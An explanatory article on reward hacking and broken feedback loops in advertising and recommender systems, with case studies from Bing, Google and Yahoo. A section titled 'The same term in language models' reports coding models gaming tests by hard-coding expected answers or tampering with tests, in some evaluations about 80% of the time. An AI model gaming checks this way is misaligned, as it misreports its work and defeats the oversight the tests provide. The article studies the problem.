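# Feedback loops and reward hacking in advertising and recommender systems

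## How a system that maximises a metric can go wrong

Advertising and recommender systems are programs that select what people see online. An advertising system picks the ads on a search page or between posts in a feed. A recommender system picks videos, posts, songs or products, usually without waiting for a query. Billions of people use services that run on these systems. Both kinds of system work by maximising a number, such as clicks, minutes watched, purchases or revenue.

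A search company wants useful results and a video service wants satisfied viewers, but server logs don't record usefulness or satisfaction as clearly as they record clicks. Engineers therefore have the system maximise a *proxy metric*, a quantity they can measure, in place of the *intended goal*, which is what they want the system to achieve. When the two diverge, the system can improve on the metric while getting worse at the goal. This error is hard to detect from within the system, because the system's own output supplies much of the data it learns from next.

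### Ranking ads and ranking posts

Someone types "pizza delivery" into Google, and Google runs an auction. According to Google's *The ad auction*, the system finds the ads whose keywords match the phrase closely enough, drops the ineligible ones (an ad for another country, say), drops those below a minimum quality and puts the rest in order. The ordering score, Ad Rank, combines the advertiser's bid with several measures of quality, as Google's *About Ad Rank* explains. One of them is the expected *click-through rate*, the share of times an item appears that end in a click. Google recalculates the score at every search. Leaving out the other ingredients, the core is a multiplication:

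score = bid per click × predicted click-through rate

An advertiser's bid per click, multiplied by the predicted chance of a click, is the money the platform can expect from one view. The industry quotes it per thousand views, as eCPM. Suppose a pizza chain bids $2 a click and the model predicts that 1% of viewers will click. The chain's ad is worth $20 per thousand views. A local shop bids only 50 cents, but the model predicts that 5% will click on its ad, so it is worth $25 and takes the top slot. In a generalised second-price auction, the type that *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) covers, an advertiser pays the lowest price that would have kept it above the next bidder, which for the shop is 40 cents a click.

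Meta's auction works similarly, except that the advertiser can choose the event. Meta's *Bidding overview* describes an "effective bid" that takes into account the bid and the probability of the result the advertiser asked for. That result may be a click or a *conversion*, an action the advertiser wants after the ad appears, such as a purchase or a sign-up.

A predicted probability helps to set both the place and the price of an ad. *Ad Click Prediction*, an account of Google's own system by McMahan, Holt and colleagues, calls such prediction central to a multi-billion dollar industry. But Snap (2022), the company behind Snapchat, pointed out that because the auction picks the highest score, an ad whose score is mistakenly high can beat the most relevant one. If five hundred ads have equal real appeal and each prediction contains a small random error, the ad with the largest overestimate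 will win.

A recommender has no bids to go by. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which draws on the experience of people who work on large recommenders, gives the usual order of work. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, crude search cuts a pool of perhaps billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for this user at this moment, and a last pass rearranges the top of the list so that ten clips of the same football match do not follow one another. The score is typically a weighted sum:

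score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(reply) + w₃ × p(share) + …

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take that action on that item, and each w is a weight that someone has to choose. Twitter was the first major social media platform to publish its version, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company, now called X, released new code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, now makes the predictions, but the final score X describes is still a weighted combination of predicted actions.

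The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose post one has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post two has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a reply counts the same as a like, post one scores higher, by 0.11 to 0.07. If a reply counts ten times as much, post two scores higher, by 0.34 to 0.20, even though the posts and the user are the same.

*Engagement* is measured user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* defines it as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy for value by definition, which is why many rankers also include other signals, such as the credibility of a source.

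### One turn of the loop

For example, a user opens a video app on Monday morning. The model scores two thousand candidate videos, and the app shows the ten with the highest scores. The user passes over nine, taps one, watches for four minutes and leaves. The app logs all of this. Overnight, a program turns the log into training labels: 1 for the video the user tapped, 0 for each of the other nine, and no label for the 1,990 candidates that the app didn't show. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit millions of such labels. On Tuesday, the updated model picks the next ten videos.

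This is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's output changes the data that it later learns from or that people use to judge it. Even in the small example, the labels can be misleading, since a tap may be accidental and a 0 may mean either that the user disliked the video or only that it was too far down for them to notice. The 1,990 missing labels also stay missing, so a video that the model underrates may never collect the clicks that would correct its score. Ad systems have the same problem with missing labels. Snap, for example, trains its ranking models on ads that won their auctions and then uses those models to score every candidate.

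A recommender needs feedback to learn anyone's taste, so feedback is not bad in itself. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a recommender that began by underestimating one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the recommender received accurate observations of clicks, the error shrank to about zero. Problems arise from a *broken feedback loop*, in which the signal returned to the system is false, late, incomplete or produced by the system itself.

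### Two optimisers

Model training is the obvious optimiser. The other is the company.

An *A/B test* randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the versions' metrics. A team usually tries a change on stored data, then in an A/B test on a small group of users, and launches it to everyone if the results are good. A company that does this hundreds of times a year is in effect searching through possible products for the one with the highest metric.

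Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write the two searches down as one problem with two levels, for YouTube's recommender:

θ\*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(D; θ, Φ)

Φ\* = the Φ that maximises M(θ\*(Φ)), within limits on cost

At the lower level, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce a loss L on the logged data D. At the upper level, engineers choose Φ, which is everything that stays fixed during training: the model's architecture, the training method and the definition of the reward. They judge Φ by the live business metrics, M. Wang and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees a link between the two levels, and that a model can improve on a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied.

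They treat M as the true target, but M is also a metric. Retention is probably closer to user satisfaction than a training loss is, but it is still measured from logs, and the upper search can sacrifice anything retention doesn't capture. *Bridging Systems* (2023) goes further and counts four levels of optimisation. It separates the ranking step from the training that makes its predictions accurate, and it adds creators and users, who adjust their own behaviour to suit themselves.

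Companies that use A/B tests to choose changes can also miss harms that develop slowly. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that Netflix's tests usually last several months, but some published tests of recommenders ran for only days or weeks. A harm that takes a year to appear would go undetected in either. Companies do have some safeguards, chiefly *guardrail metrics*, which a change may not worsen even if it improves the main metric, but these protect only what somebody thought to measure.

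Language models now do much of this work. At YouTube, agents built on Google's Gemini propose changes to the recommender, including new reward definitions, and run the live experiments. Wang and colleagues report on the order of a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to ten in the human workflow. The statistically significant gains in the YouTube-wide metric were between 0.03% and 0.08% per launch. When effects are this small, a change can appear to help by chance. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in a similar system at the Chinese company NetEase, which completed 1,586 offline evaluations over several months. Whenever the system keeps a change, the new version becomes the baseline for later trials. Some of those changes scored well only by luck, but the best recorded score still climbs steadily. Zhang and colleagues call this a "KEEP ratchet". People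 at both companies still review the results before a full launch, but those results now come from a much heavier search for changes that raise the metric.

Neither model training nor product testing needs bad intent to go wrong. Training is a calculation and has no intentions, and an analyst who approves a winning test may sincerely believe, based on the result, that users like the change.

### Misspecification, hacking and Goodhart's law

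*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between the proxy metric and the intended goal that changes which behaviour scores best. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy metric by behaviour that does not serve, or harms, the intended goal. A misspecified metric can be used for years without consequence, and hacking happens when a search for higher scores finds the flaw. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as many points as possible, but the terms are now also used for recommenders. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news recommender that should offer a balanced mix of stories but instead amplifies polarising ones because they get more engagement.

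*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the flaws in proxy metrics into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly, as when a feed counts shares too heavily and complaints too lightly. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the intended one, such as watch time for satisfaction. In an error of scope, the proxy covers only part of what matters, such as a single week or a single app.

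They then built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings and trained programs on them. In five of the nine, the true reward fell, and in four of those it fell abruptly as the model grew and its behaviour suddenly changed. One setting was a motorway junction, where the designers wanted short journeys but used average speed as the proxy. Smaller models let cars merge, but larger ones stopped them on the ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised both the average speed and the average journey time. In most of the nine cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a good correlation at the outset is little protection.

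The general principle is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure", in the wording of *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). The same paper has a simple model of why. Write the proxy as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true quality, s is some irrelevant feature that also earns reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is how well the proxy matches the goal. For a news feed, q might be how informative an article is and s how lurid its headline. While nobody selects on r, a high r is fair evidence of a high q. Once a system searches thousands of articles for the highest r, and writers learn what it picks, lurid headlines are often the cheaper way to the top.

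### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition in 2022. A policy, π, is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and J(π) is the reward it earns on average. Write J_P for the proxy and J_T for the true reward. The pair is hackable if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ such that

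J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_T(π) > J_T(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although cleaning both is worth twice as much. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is not hackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another while being worth less.

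Unhackable proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable only when they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. By that standard, almost every metric in advertising is hackable.

The definition is so strict that it has limited practical use. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the policy that training finds will do good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more practical test. It starts from a base policy and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. This test suits launch decisions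 because the base policy can be the current product.

Invented figures for two page layouts illustrate both definitions. Layout A, the current one, gets a click on 2% of views, and half of those clicks are useful to the person who made them. Layout B gets a click on 3% of views, but only a fifth of those clicks are useful.

| | Layout A | Layout B |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
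| Clicks (proxy metric) | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Useful clicks (intended goal) | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Useful clicks as a share of views | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Layout B scores 50% higher than layout A on the proxy metric, but useful clicks fall from 1.0% to 0.6% of views. This satisfies the inequalities above, with A as π and B as π′. It also satisfies the second test. Under A, the correlation between a view ending in a click and a view ending in a useful click is about 0.70, which most analysts would accept. Under B, the correlation drops to 0.44 and the true reward is lower than under A.

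An A/B test on clicks would not stop the company from launching layout B. About 4,000 views of each layout would normally be enough to show that B gets more clicks, and a larger test would only increase confidence in the wrong choice. A guardrail on useful clicks would stop the launch, but someone would have to measure usefulness, perhaps by surveying a sample of users, and the company chose clicks as its metric because they are much easier to collect. The launch also degrades the training data. Useless clicks made up half of the positive labels from layout A but make up four in five from layout B, and the next model learns to predict them.

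### The same term in language models

In 2026 much of the discussion of reward hacking concerns language models, where the term has the same meaning. Developers train coding models to pass automatic tests, as a proxy for writing working code, and the models learn to pass by other means, such as writing the expected answers into the program or tampering with the tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collects the evidence. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. In an earlier METR test, adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions left the rate at 80%. Studies disagree on whether more capable models hack rewards more often, but the models' methods have become more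 elaborate, and nobody has a fix that keeps working as the models improve.

Rogero describes a feedback loop at OpenAI much like those in recommender systems. OpenAI trained a scoring model to reward a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned them more, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins.

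Investigators can sometimes read a language model's plan because the model writes it out. In one benchmark that Rogero cites, 72% of hacking episodes came with an explicit rationale. A click predictor doesn't produce written explanations, so investigators of advertising and feeds have to rely on experiments, audits and complaints.

### Where loops break

Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops by what the system's decision changes. A sampling loop changes who remains in the pool of users, an individual loop changes the users themselves, a feature loop changes what the system records about them, an outcome loop changes the outcome the system predicts, and an ML model loop changes the data that trains the next model. They call a loop adversarial when people respond strategically to get a better decision. They designed the scheme to study bias, but it also fits most of the ways that maximising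 a metric can go wrong.

1. The signal is false. The log holds a click, a query or a sale, and the interest behind it is missing or is the opposite of what analysts assume, as when a bug that worsened Bing's search results raised queries and revenue. Where outsiders fake the signal because the system pays for it, the loop is adversarial.

2. The signal arrives before the cost. An extra ad earns money today, and the annoyance shows up months later as fewer visits. A sampling loop can hide even that, because the people who leave stop producing data. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users in 1,000 to 89.

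3. The cost falls on others. When a fraudulent ad robs someone, the platform has its fee and the advertiser has its conversion. The loss may never enter the data at all. None of the five loops describes this case, since the problem is a loop that nobody built.

4. The system makes its own data. Only the items it shows get labels (an ML model loop), and an item's place on the page affects whether anyone clicks it (an outcome loop). The model then learns partly from its own earlier choices.

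5. A learned stand-in replaces the feedback. Real users are slow and expensive to ask, so developers train a *reward model*, whose predicted score takes the place of real feedback during training. Any error in that model becomes something for the next optimiser to find, with no user in the loop to object.

6. The users change. In another simulation by Pagan and colleagues, an individual loop, each recommendation pulled the user's interest towards what the system had shown. People who began mildly interested became keen, the rest lost interest, and two camps formed. This is the hardest break to detect with a metric. The system can serve people exactly what they now want, and score well on an honest survey, after shifting what they want towards whatever it finds easiest to predict.

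## Bing: worse search results that raised queries and revenue

During an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presents the case as one of five test results that puzzled Microsoft's analysts. The bug looked like a large improvement by the goals Bing had set, since two of its executives' main long-term goals were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. Many projects had incentives to raise these numbers.

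Bing's goal was to provide useful results, but a programming mistake that made them worse improved the proxy metrics. No person or algorithm had been trying to exploit those metrics. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if the short-term metrics had matched Bing's goals, Microsoft should have made its results worse on purpose.

### Why both numbers went up

Someone who searches for "flights lisbon" and gets a page of useless links might try "cheap flights to lisbon" and then "lisbon airline tickets", which Bing would count as three queries. Bing counted the same words sent twice in a row within half an hour as one query, so rewording a search raised the count but immediately repeating it did not.

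The ads gained clicks for a different reason. They compete with the unpaid results on the same page. When those results are bad, an airline's ad may be the most relevant thing on the page, even though the ad has not improved.

If queries rose by exactly 10% and revenue by exactly 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10). Extra searching alone would then account for about a third of the extra revenue, and higher revenue per query would account for most of the rest.

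The clicks were real and advertisers paid for them, so nothing in the accounts would have looked wrong. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to that of a shop raising its prices, where revenue rises at first and then customers gradually leave for a competitor.

### Splitting the query count

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues wrote the monthly query count as a product of three factors:

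distinct queries = users × (sessions ÷ user) × (distinct queries ÷ session)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. If a search engine is supposed to help people finish quickly, queries per session should fall. But people who give up also send fewer queries, so the fall is good only if they found what they wanted. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. The number of users should rise too in the long run, but a test can't measure that because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group.

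Some invented numbers show how the total can mislead in both directions.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Worse results, first month | 1,000 | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22,050 |
| Worse results, a year later | 900 | 8 | 2.25 | 16,200 |
| Better results, first month | 1,000 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 18,360 |
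| Better results, a year later | 1,100 | 11 | 1.8 | 21,780 |

A one-month test judged on queries would favour the worse results by a wide margin and reject the better ones for losing 8%. A year later, the better results produce more queries than the worse ones. Sessions per user favours the better results from the first month, falling 2% with the worse results and rising 2% with the better ones. Bing made it a key component of its main criterion for judging experiments. Raising revenue was still a legitimate aim as long as it didn't reduce sessions per user.

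Sessions per user is the better metric, but it is less sensitive. Suppose the number of sessions varies so much between people that its standard deviation equals its mean. By a common rule of thumb (16 × variance ÷ difference²), a test then needs about 40,000 users in each group to detect a 2% change reliably. Detecting a 10% rise in queries, with the same relative spread, would take only 1,600 per group. Running the test longer doesn't necessarily help. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics didn't shrink as a test continued.

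Sessions per user is also a proxy, since someone who fails to find a flight before lunch and tries again afterwards adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count completed tasks, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began. They saw the same problem in Bing's marketing, where a team buying ads to bring people to the search engine might bid more for ads that lead to long sessions, and so pay to send people to mediocre result pages.

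### Catching a false win

The account of the bug does not explain how Bing's team noticed it, but Microsoft's routine checks are better documented. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes twelve ways the company's analysts had misread test results. Most Microsoft teams computed hundreds of metrics for each experiment but used only a handful to decide on a launch. They used the rest to check that they were interpreting that handful correctly.

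The simplest check is to distrust surprising results. Twyman's law holds that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were designed to improve, so a change that appears to add 30% to revenue needs an explanation before anyone accepts it. People tend to accept surprising gains without the investigation they would give to losses, so Microsoft set its system to raise alerts and stop experiments automatically when a metric moved unexpectedly far in either direction.

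A test on the MSN home page came close to misleading its team in the same way. The page had a button that took people to Outlook.com, and the new version replaced it with one that opened the mail program on their computer. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the unchanged button next to it rose by 27%. Retention and satisfaction didn't change, and the extra clicks on the mail button shrank quickly each day. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that confused users kept clicking the mail button in the hope that it would work as before, and may have tried the one next to it to find out whether other buttons were broken too. Microsoft stopped the test midway. A similar error in the Windows Store produced a milder version of the Bing result. One type of page loaded with no content, people repeatedly tried to open it, and page views rose by 10%.

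Page load time was one guardrail metric on Bing and MSN. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, so Microsoft tolerated small increases and generally blocked features that caused large ones.

Data-quality checks test whether the experiment worked. One check is to give both groups the same product (an A/A test) and confirm that statistically significant differences appear only about 5% of the time. Another is to count the people in each group. If a million users should split evenly but the count is 501,500 to 498,500, something is probably removing people from one side, because chance would produce a gap that large only about three times in a thousand.

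An MSN team increased the number of slides in a picture carousel from 12 to 16. Engagement appeared to fall, and the group with more slides had fewer users than planned. The cause was a bot filter that looked partly for accounts with unusually many actions. Some real users engaged so much with the extra slides that the filter classified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team adjusted the filter, the results showed a large gain in engagement. If the team hadn't checked the number of users in each group, Microsoft might have rejected a good change.

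Analysts can also break a metric into its components, as Kohavi and colleagues did with queries. In another MSN test, links opened in a new browser tab, and the average load time of the home page rose by 8.32%, far too much for a one-line code change. The number of home-page loads had fallen by 7.8%. People with the old version returned to the home page with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. People with the new version still had the home page open, so they didn't need to reload it. For example, nine loads of 2 seconds and one of 0.2 seconds average 1.82 seconds. Without the fast load, the average rises to 2 seconds, about 10% more, though no page has become slower.

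Some of these checks would have missed the Bing bug. It changed what people saw but not which group they were in, so the number of users in each group would have looked normal. A check of load times might also have missed it, because useless links can load as fast as good ones. The size of the gains would have been the first warning. Separating queries per session from the number of sessions would then have shown that people were searching more in each session without coming back more often.

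### The same argument at Google

Seven years later, managers at Google were arguing about the same metric, in emails that became public as exhibits in *United States v. Google*, the US government's antitrust case over search. On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler, of the ads group, announced a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was likely to fall well short for the quarter. Fisher (2019) forwarded his message to Ben Gomes, the head of search, in *Fwd: CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*. The message listed slow growth in queries as the first of three causes.

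The search team was already unhappy about a draft company goal to increase commercial queries by 2% that year. In the email thread that ends with Gomes (2019), *Re: Getting ridiculous*, Shashi Thakur, who led a large part of search engineering, compared Google to a shopping mall. Each shop is a task the user wants to do, each product they look at is a query and each purchase is an ad click. The mall does well when people return often, but if it also helps them get in and out of each shop quickly, they will look at fewer products per visit. Thakur concluded that his team couldn't finely optimise for queries without giving up its work on making searches more efficient.

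Nick Fox, who ran product for search, proposed a compromise in which the team could count projects that reasonably added queries, provided they looked good on other metrics, and ignore projects that reduced queries. Thakur objected that it was the same product and the same user. He had a point, because Fox's rule would give a team credit for making people search more but none for saving them a search. Gomes replied to Fox that search was "getting too close to the money".

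The code yellow ended after seven weeks. Prabhakar Raghavan, who would replace Gomes the following year, wrote that "heroic RPM engineering", meaning work to raise revenue per thousand, had solved the revenue problem, but that query growth was still weak and would need "drastic steps". Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, and a government lawyer read parts of it in court in October 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), Gomes wrote, "We could increase queries quite easily in the short term in user-negative ways". Search Engine Land printed his examples, which were turning off spelling correction, turning off ranking improvements, and putting suggested refinements all over the page. Gomes added that "the easy ways are almost all bad". Turning off spelling correction would raise queries the same way the Bing bug did, since anyone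 who mistyped a word would have to search again.

Gomes testified that these were things Google "would never do". He said he had written the draft in a moment of annoyance and did not believe he had sent it. He also said that the ads team wanted to keep users for the long run as much as he did. The draft is evidence of what a well-placed executive thought the metric would reward, but not that Google did any of it. However, Gomes also testified that Google could not increase queries directly except by doing a better job, which his draft contradicts.

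Google responded with a new metric, "semantic user needs", which groups searches with similar meanings within one visit. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries for one need. The metric is close to the task count Kohavi and colleagues had wanted. It removes most of the reward for making people rephrase, as long as the software groups their searches correctly.

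Ryan Moulton, an engineer who has worked on Google's ranking for over 18 years, described a similar way of counting searches in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse, and that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative. He was defending his employer, but his account fits the Bing case, where queries per user rose because each task took more queries.

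### What a short test misses

In his draft, Gomes also warned that using queries to judge launches would have "a subtly bad effect" even if Google ruled out the obviously bad ideas. Suppose a company launches a hundred changes, each of which makes the results slightly worse and raises queries by 0.1%. Together they add about 10.5%, roughly what the Bing bug did. No single experiment's result would look odd enough for anyone to invoke Twyman's law, and each change would reduce sessions per user by far too little to measure.

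Small effects are hard to detect even with a sound metric. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN test in which page views per user rose by 0.5%, enough to matter to the business, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. The lack of a significant difference was therefore almost no evidence about whether the change had done harm. Chance can also produce false gains. A key satisfaction metric at Bing once rose with a p-value of 0.029, and the gain disappeared when the team repeated the test with twice the traffic. Bing repeats every test in which a key metric improves, which is one defence against the "KEEP ratchet" that engineers at NetEase observed.

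Effects that change over time are harder to deal with. In a four-week test of Microsoft's Edge browser, a one-off prompt asked people to add a favourite site to the new-tab page. Clicks on the favourites rose by 2.07%. Analysts found that the whole gain came during the visit with the prompt, with no significant change in later visits. They could find this because the effect faded within the four weeks. For effects that unfold over a longer period than the test, companies use long-term holdouts, which are groups kept on an old or altered version for months. Google used this method to study how users learn to ignore ads.

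An average can also hide a group that is worse off. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) simulated 80 A/B tests on stored data from advertising and video recommendation to find out how well early engagement predicts later outcomes. Overall, the early metrics pointed in the right direction more than 96% of the time. But a measure of how often the relationship failed within particular groups of users was 68% for video, compared with 13% for advertising. A recommender team that relies on the average could therefore misjudge the effect on many users.

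### Experiments on AI-driven ranking

Ranking systems now consist of many models on shared machines, and an experiment on one part can break another. *Experimenting with AI-Driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025), a conference talk from October 2025, discusses this problem at Meta, where hundreds of engineers continually test changes to models. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta platform that replays recorded user requests through a new version before launch. The new version serves no real users, but some of its calls still reach the machines that serve them.

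In one incident, replayed requests repeatedly triggered an old timing bug in a shared ranking service, causing its servers to crash and restart. In another, a ranking change sent wrongly shaped data to the service that runs the prediction models and took down servers until someone restarted them. Alarms went off quickly in the first case, but they identified only the failing service, not the experiment responsible. Meta now runs monitors that watch the shared services and, where the error records allow, match errors to the experiment that sent the request. Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service. A/B tests can also miss this kind of fault, because a failure on shared machines can hurt both groups equally.

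Catching a bug like Bing's requires judging the search results themselves, because a server can return useless links without any error that a crash monitor would detect. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this with a language model. Product experts write a policy on what counts as a relevant result and grade a few hundred examples. The model applies the policy to grade each result from 0 to 4, and a smaller model trained to imitate it can grade over ten million results a day. LinkedIn repeatedly corrected the policy, the experts' labels and the model's mistakes, which raised the model's agreement with the experts from 0.67 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In use, the system detected drops in quality that engagement metrics had missed.

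That check is only partly independent, because LinkedIn also uses the judge's grades to train the models that serve its search results. Those models could learn to produce results that the judge mistakenly grades highly.

In some companies, an AI agent also interprets test results. *AgentX* (2026) describes an agent for an industrial recommender that ends each A/B test with a verdict of keep, extend or discard. One bad guardrail reading does not automatically rule out a change, because it could be random noise. The agent looks at a composite of several indicators and passes serious warnings to a person. The danger is that a gain in one indicator can offset a loss in another. An agent weighing a 30% rise in revenue against a 2% fall in sessions could well have recommended keeping the Bing bug, unless its designers had given sessions enough weight or the person who received the warning knew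 why revenue had gone up.

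## Yahoo and Google: accidental clicks counted as interest

Many ad clicks on phones come from people who meant to scroll, close a window or press a button beside the ad. They go straight back when the advertiser's page opens, but the log records the click like any other. Researchers at Yahoo worked mainly on what advertisers should pay for these clicks and how to keep them out of the training data. Google changed the ads so that fewer accidental clicks would count.

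### What slips do to the ranking

Accidental and deliberate clicks both get the label 1 in a click model's training data. *Unbiased Filtering Of Accidental Clicks in Verizon Media Native Advertising* (Kaplan and Shtoff, 2023) compared two campaigns in the same position on one site. The second campaign's click-through rate was 45.5% higher, but its rate of clicks followed by a visit of under three seconds was only 6.1% higher. Accidental clicks depend mostly on the site, the position and the device, so they add roughly the same number of clicks to any ad shown there.

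Accidental clicks can change which ad wins. Suppose they add one click per hundred views. A shoe shop bids $1 a click and 1% of viewers are interested in its ad, while a casino bids $1.50 and 0.5% are interested. Counting only interested clicks, the shoe ad is worth $10 per thousand views and the casino ad $7.50. With accidental clicks included, they are worth $20 and $22.50, so the casino wins even though its ad interests half as many viewers. The second ranking is correct as a forecast of revenue, because advertisers pay for accidental clicks too. Kaplan and Shtoff describe the extreme case of a site that produces only accidental clicks, where the most profitable ad is the one with the highest bid.

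Accidental clicks also distort what the model learns about people. If someone taps a casino ad by mistake, training raises the predicted interest of similar users, who then see more casino ads. *Semantics-Aware Denoising* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which poor recommendations lead to more accidental clicks, which further degrade the data. It proposes giving a click less weight in training when the item has little in common with the user's history, but this method can't distinguish a new interest from an accidental click.

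An accidental click initially benefits the publisher, who owns the app or site, and the ad network, which places the ad and shares the advertiser's payment with the publisher. The publisher therefore has a reason to leave an ad too close to a button. The advertiser pays for a visit the user didn't intend, and the user loses a few seconds. The network can lose money later if advertisers notice and spend their budgets elsewhere.

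### Finding the accidents

Nobody labels accidental clicks, so Yahoo had to infer them from *dwell time*, the time between the tap on the ad and the user's return to the app. Tolomei, Lalmas and colleagues (2018), in *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!*, first checked whether dwell time was related to an ad's value. Across 40 ads, a typical click that led to a conversion had a dwell time of about 308 seconds, against 26 seconds for other clicks. Part of that gap exists because buyers have to stay to fill in the order form.

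They assumed that each ad attracts three kinds of click: accidental ones, short ones from people who meant to look but didn't like the page, and long ones. The dwell times then follow a mixture of three distributions:

f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x)

Here x is the dwell time, f₁, f₂ and f₃ describe how it varies within each kind of click, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are each kind's share of the clicks, which add up to 1. Each f is log-normal, so the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, the difference between two and three seconds is far larger than the difference between 100 and 101.

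The researchers fitted the curves with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that starts from a guess, estimates how likely each click is to belong to each group, re-estimates the groups from those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. They also fitted one and two groups and applied a penalty for complexity, so a third group was kept only if it improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. They used two one-month samples from Yahoo's mobile apps, each with about 10,000 ads and 6.5 million clicks. On the main app, three groups fitted best for 82.5% of the ads in one sample and 65.4% in the other.

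For those ads, Tolomei and colleagues treated the first group of clicks as accidental and used its median, e to the power μ₁, as the ad's threshold, where μ₁ is the centre of the first bell curve. The median threshold across ads was 2.1 seconds in one sample and 2.2 in the other. They used a larger sample of 120,000 ads and 70 million clicks over three weeks to set one threshold per app, and Yahoo put this version into production. The distribution of thresholds barely changed from week to week. Its median was again 2.1 seconds overall, 2.44 on Android and 1.80 on iPhones and iPads.

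Stable thresholds show that the method measures something consistently, but they don't prove that the first group consists of mistakes. A passing remark that the share of accidental clicks changed after one app changed its interface is better evidence, because a new layout should change how often people click by mistake. The threshold is also conservative. It is set at the first group's median, so under the model it misses about half of the accidental clicks.

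### What the advertiser still paid

Yahoo could have stopped charging for these clicks. Tolomei and colleagues thought that would cost the network and its publishers too much, and proposed a discount:

price of an accidental click = normal price × (N_app ÷ N_best)

N is the share of an app's clicks that are not accidental, and the best app is the one with the highest share. If 95% of clicks are deliberate on the best app and 76% on another, an accidental click on the second costs 80% of the normal price. For apps with little data, a more cautious version uses confidence limits for N instead of the raw shares, which makes the discounts smaller. On Yahoo's data, the charge was 64% to 79% of the normal price, depending on the app and the version, except on the best app, which gave no discount.

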